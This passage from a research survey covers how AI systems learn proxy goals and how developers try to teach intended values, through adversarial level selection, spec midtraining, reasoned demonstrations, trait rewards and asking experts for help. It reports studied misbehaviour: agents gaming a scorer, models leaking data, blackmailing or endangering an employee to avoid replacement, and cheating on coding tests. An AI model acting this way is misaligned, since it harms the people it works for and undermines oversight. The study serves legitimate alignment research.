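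A system's reasoning is more convincing when the system gives something up to act on it and when the reasoning predicts what the system does next. The Hugging Face case is fairly strong on both counts. Hundreds of agents wrote about the scorer, and many used their limited budgets to investigate how it worked. Their false belief that the scorer checked their methods also explains why they carried on after finding the answers.

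Being more confident about a motive requires changing the supposed reason for the behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. If the coding agent writes that it patched 1900 because the developers wanted this, the developers can tell it that they don't. If it still makes the patch when it expects the wrong test to count, but stops when it learns that a corrected test will decide its score, the score is a better explanation than the one it gave. An agent that recognises the experiment could still choose its answer to suit the experimenters, so this method is least reliable for scheming, the motive that matters most.

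## Can training be changed so that the intended value is learned?

A system can keep pursuing a proxy when its training contains too few situations in which the proxy and the intended value lead to different behavior. Developers could add more of these situations, but they often don't know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who showed how training on average reward can produce an agent that pursues a proxy, propose using a second program, the adversary, to find such situations. It searches for game levels in which the agent does much worse than it could.

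A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls well short of the best possible true reward. A proxy-distinguishing shift is a move from training, where distinguishing levels are rare, to deployment, where they are more common.

### Training against the worst levels

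The adversary tries to maximise the agent's regret, which is

regret = best possible average reward on a level − the agent's average reward on it

If the coin has moved in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right and misses the moved coin has an average regret of only 0.01, so ordinary training on that fixed mix may still produce this agent. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses a new mix of levels for each policy, and the goal is to find the policy with the lowest regret on its worst mix. Against the agent that always runs right, the adversary would choose only levels with a moved coin, which would raise the average regret to 1.

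Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret rules out the proxy. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy plays every level optimally, with zero regret. If training gets within ε of that policy's worst-case regret, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, so its average regret in deployment is also at most ε, whatever mix of levels it meets.

An adversary that only minimised the agent's score would not give the same guarantee. It could choose mazes where a wall seals off the cheese, so every policy scores 0 and the agent has nothing to learn. Regret on those mazes is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret does not choose them.

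The researchers tested the method in three small maze games. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third game was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

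With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal in the dish game once about 1% of levels were distinguishing, but they needed about 10% in the other two games. The 2% that largely fixed the coin agent may therefore not be enough for other tasks.

The simpler of two adversaries saved levels on which the agent had high regret and reused them. The more advanced one also made small changes to the saved levels. In the corner game, both produced agents that generalised correctly when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The advanced adversary produced such agents in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 underlying levels was distinguishing, if it was given the best possible score on each level.

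A program can calculate the best score in a small maze, but that condition is hard to meet elsewhere. The researchers also tried a more realistic estimate, the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely achieved a high score by luck when chests were scarce, so the estimate was unreliable, and the advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training. An agent that pursues a proxy may seldom reach the better outcome by chance, so this weakness affects the cases the method is meant to fix.

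Developers can use minimax regret without knowing the proxy, but they need a reward that is correct on distinguishing levels and a way to generate those levels. When the training levels included no distinguishing ones, the advanced adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them. The test levels were therefore unusual compared with the training levels, but they came from a space the adversary could in principle search. If a feature stays constant throughout that space, as Alice's habit of meeting friends in restaurants did before the pandemic, the adversary can't expose a proxy based on it.

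### Telling the model what the examples mean

Developers can't write training examples for every situation a language model will meet, but they can describe the value behind the examples they do write. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on artificially generated documents about its Model Spec, a description of how its developers want it to behave. The documents also explain why they want this behavior, and are meant to help the model learn the intended value from the fine-tuning examples that follow.

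They first tested this on preferences about cheese. Fine-tuning examples such as preferring cream cheese to Brie fit both a preference for affordable things and a preference for American things. They gave two copies of Llama 3.1-8B documents with different explanations, one based on affordability and the other on American culture, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples. The first model came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. The cheese data had included neither kind of question.

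The documents could have taught these values on their own, with the cheese examples adding little. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this in an approximate reproduction with six models. For each, they calculated

(both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

where each term is the rate of choices that fit the value. Suppose the rate is 50% with neither, 60% with documents only and 55% with cheese only. If the two effects simply add up, the rate with both will be 65% and the result will be 0. A rate of 80% would give 15 percentage points, which would mean that the documents had changed what the model learned from the cheese.

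Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six gave a clearly positive result, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an effect of 16 points for American values but none for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance. Documents can change what models learn from ambiguous examples, but the effect is unreliable in small models.

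Li and colleagues found a larger effect in a test of harmful behaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The researchers wrote a Model Spec about self-preservation, which explained, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgement. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that fitted the spec.

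Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and found similar figures. But the advantage of midtraining may shrink as developers use more fine-tuning data. In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone also brought the rate close to zero when enough data was used.

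Li and colleagues compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third split them into many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

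Developers who use this method have to know which value they want, but not every proxy the model might learn instead. The email test was well outside the fine-tuning data because it involved long tasks with tools and a threat the model had to discover for itself. But it did not surprise the researchers, who had written the spec with self-preservation in mind.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

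*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with the same kind of behaviour in its own models. The researchers attribute it mainly to a gap in safety training, which for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

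The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. Every example showed the assistant turning down an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage or similar harm. They then generated new answers to such scenarios under an instruction to think carefully about ethics and transparency, and removed the instruction before training. These answers reached the same decisions but discussed the reasons more. In a third dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant itself faced no temptations.

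| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
| Good decisions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good decisions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

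In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document about Claude's intended character and values. Leaving out this step removed most of the benefit. The rewrite may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the instruction about ethics may have improved the answers in other ways. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, though it does show that merely demonstrating the right decision is a weak way to teach the intended value.

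Training on scenarios close to the test also meant that the test could no longer be used to detect a wider problem. It lowered the rate of harmful actions in the test without improving behaviour on a separate automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios close to the test. The advice data produced the best result on the separate assessment, which is better evidence of a general improvement than a low rate of harmful actions on the original test.

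Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behaved well. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In an experiment with a smaller model, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect any of these methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating.

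### Stories that made little difference

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that a model behaved notably better after training on documents in which fictional AI systems chose good actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much weaker effect using that paper's documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which the AI systems chose good actions, and a second copy on documents in which they chose bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training.

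On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst, as expected. The gap mostly disappeared in more realistic chats, where both copies did at least as well as the copy trained on no documents, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did best on one test. When the models worked as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

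Much of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's results comes from differences in experimental setup. OpenAI's documents were stories about AI systems in general and did not explain a spec. The researchers also left out later training on the intended behaviour, to measure the effect of the documents alone. Li and colleagues found that documents alone were far less effective than documents combined with that training. The two companies' results agree on blackmail, where OpenAI's model also behaved better after training on documents about good AI systems than after training on documents about bad ones.

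### How 164 examples changed the lesson

Baines and colleagues gave the combined method a harder test in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can hire the cheapest crew or follow a Charter, a set of rules for sharing work fairly with no reference to cost. They trained a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the Charter also meant hiring the cheapest crew.

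When the Charter and the lowest price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Another model had the same fine-tuning but had read about profit-seeking dispatchers, and it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is the same result as in the cheese experiment, but the test is cleaner because the Charter was invented, so the model could not have had earlier associations with it.

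The researchers then replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the Charter's choice. The model followed the Charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. When they instead made 2% of the profit-seeking model's examples favour the Charter, it chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

This is a reasonable inference from the examples, even if it makes the value look fragile. "Hire the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 decisions, while "follow the Charter" fits only 98%. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the Charter, and expects the cheapest crew to be chosen in 5% of conflicts by a dispatcher who follows the Charter but makes mistakes, and in, say, 95% by a profit-seeker. Each conflicting example then favours profit by 19 to 1, so three are enough to overturn the initial odds. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving the coin in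 2% of levels greatly reduced the preference for the right-hand end. A few distinguishing examples can outweigh much other training, whether they favour the intended value or the proxy. So if a small share of a developer's rewards or demonstrations mistakenly favour a proxy, explaining the intended value beforehand may not help much.

The effect was weaker with the original spec about self-preservation. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that violated the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, the rate was 65%. Qwen3 changed more gradually. The midtraining documents therefore gave only partial protection against bad examples.

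Talking to the model would not have revealed the change in the dispatcher. Before and after the researchers added the conflicting examples, the model described the Charter equally well and said about equally often that it preferred rules to profit.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers also hope that a model will apply parts of a spec that the fine-tuning examples never show. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on examples of five clauses of the Charter but not of two others, which the model had only read about in midtraining. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without midtraining. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions.

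In a second test, models read about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language with several odd rules. GLM-4.5-Air then followed four of these rules 75% of the time on questions designed to require them. Fine-tuning on Python 4 programs that used four other rules, but none of the tested ones, reduced the rate to 50%. In the smallest model, the rate fell from 48% to 9%.

This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' hope that training on part of a character will bring out the rest. The difference may be due to the kind of content being taught. Honesty, care and respect for oversight go together in much of the text a model has read, so examples of one could plausibly strengthen the others. A rule about ending every line with two semicolons has no such connection to a rule about putting underscores in large numbers. If this is the reason, explanations should generalise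 better for familiar values than for arbitrary rules, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

Later reinforcement learning also affects whether values learned from documents last. In a version of the dispatcher task based on Gemma 4, midtraining raised the rate of following the Charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Both kinds of training used decisions in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the Charter. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the Charter and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. Anthropic's improvements survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which the constitution also favours, whereas the rewards for OpenAI's model and the dispatcher were neutral about the value in question. Values from documents may therefore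 last only if later rewards support them, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

A model can also accept the claims in the documents without this having the intended effect on later training. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), documents convinced a model that exploiting flaws in its reward was compatible with good behaviour. Misalignment still spread when the model learned to exploit such flaws, but inoculation prompting did stop the spread.

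### Rewarding good traits

If later rewards can erase a value, developers can try to reward the value itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. For example, if a user asked for a confident summary of a medical study that the assistant couldn't verify, the criteria would reward the assistant for admitting that and making only claims that someone can check.

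These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the new model did significantly worse on three. Its scores on science and programming tests also rose.

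The most informative experiment used only conversations about health as training data. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones about deception and cheating in code. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although nothing in the health conversations showed it how to behave in such tasks. This is in some ways the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour has broad effects.

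Another control kept the conversations from all fields but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the 15 traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations checked, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven. So the gains came from rewarding the traits, not from exposure to difficult conversations.

Part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests. It refused 23.9% instead of 13.2% on the evaluations, and 2.7% instead of 1.5% in everyday chats. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real use of the company's products, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The average gain on these was only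 3.6 points, so improvements on artificial tests may overstate the benefit to users.

The new model was also harder to push towards bad behaviour. When a prompt told the models to give misleading medical advice, the average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.12 for the new model and by 0.25 for the comparison model. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both about equally, so the new model had not just become less responsive to instructions. It also deteriorated less after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. However, the comparison model in that experiment had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general.

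As with a spec, developers must be able to describe what they want, but they don't have to identify the proxy. The health experiment tested behaviour far from the training data in subject and format, but the underlying trait may not have been new, because a reward for admitting uncertainty about a medical study and a test for deception both favour honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this overlap and think it is probably why the method works. The criteria must also be accurate measures of good behaviour. A model could learn to sound careful without being careful if that satisfied them. Corrections to reward models, such as training on ties, are meant to reduce this problem.

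### Asking for help when the situation is unfamiliar

These methods all try to give the system the right value before deployment. An agent that has learned the wrong goal might still avoid harm if it noticed that something had changed and asked for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and a second agent, the expert, was trained with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the next move for it.

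They expected an agent to be less certain of its next move in an unfamiliar situation, so they based the threshold for asking for help on its certainty during training. For instance, it might ask whenever the probability of its most likely move was lower than in 80% of training steps. They also tried a program that looks for unusual inputs, in either the screen image or the agent's internal activity.

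The agent collected more coins with every method of asking an expert for help than it did alone. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain, and about as well as asking when it detected unusual inputs. When the agent asked based on uncertainty, it mostly did so after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and by then it had usually passed the coin. Random requests often came earlier, when the expert could still guide it to the coin.

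An agent can be completely certain while pursuing the wrong goal. If running right has always worked in training, the agent has no reason to hesitate when the coin is in the middle of the level. Its uncertainty reflects how sure it is of its next action given the goal it learned, so low uncertainty doesn't show that the goal is the intended one.

To see how much the timing could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask for help. With the first, which used the screen image, the agent asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when none was. With the second, which used only the agent's internal activity, it asked 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both programs did far better than the earlier methods, but developers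 normally can't train on the situations they are trying to prepare for.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. The coin was never useful as a separate cue during training, so the network may have learned to ignore it. However, they examined only the layer just before the output. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied tracked the cheese about halfway through its layers, so the coin agent might have detected coins in earlier layers and then discarded the information. In either case, a method that relies on the final layers would have trouble detecting that the coin had moved.

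Asking for help does not require developers to know the proxy, and it was tested on levels that the agent had never trained on. But it does require an expert who knows the right action, and the expert in this experiment had learned from moved coins, which the agent's training lacked. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for the harder problem of learning when to ask without practising with the expert beforehand. It covers a range of environments and provides simulated experts. The agent has to cope with a changed environment and a new source of help at the same time, as it probably would in deployment.
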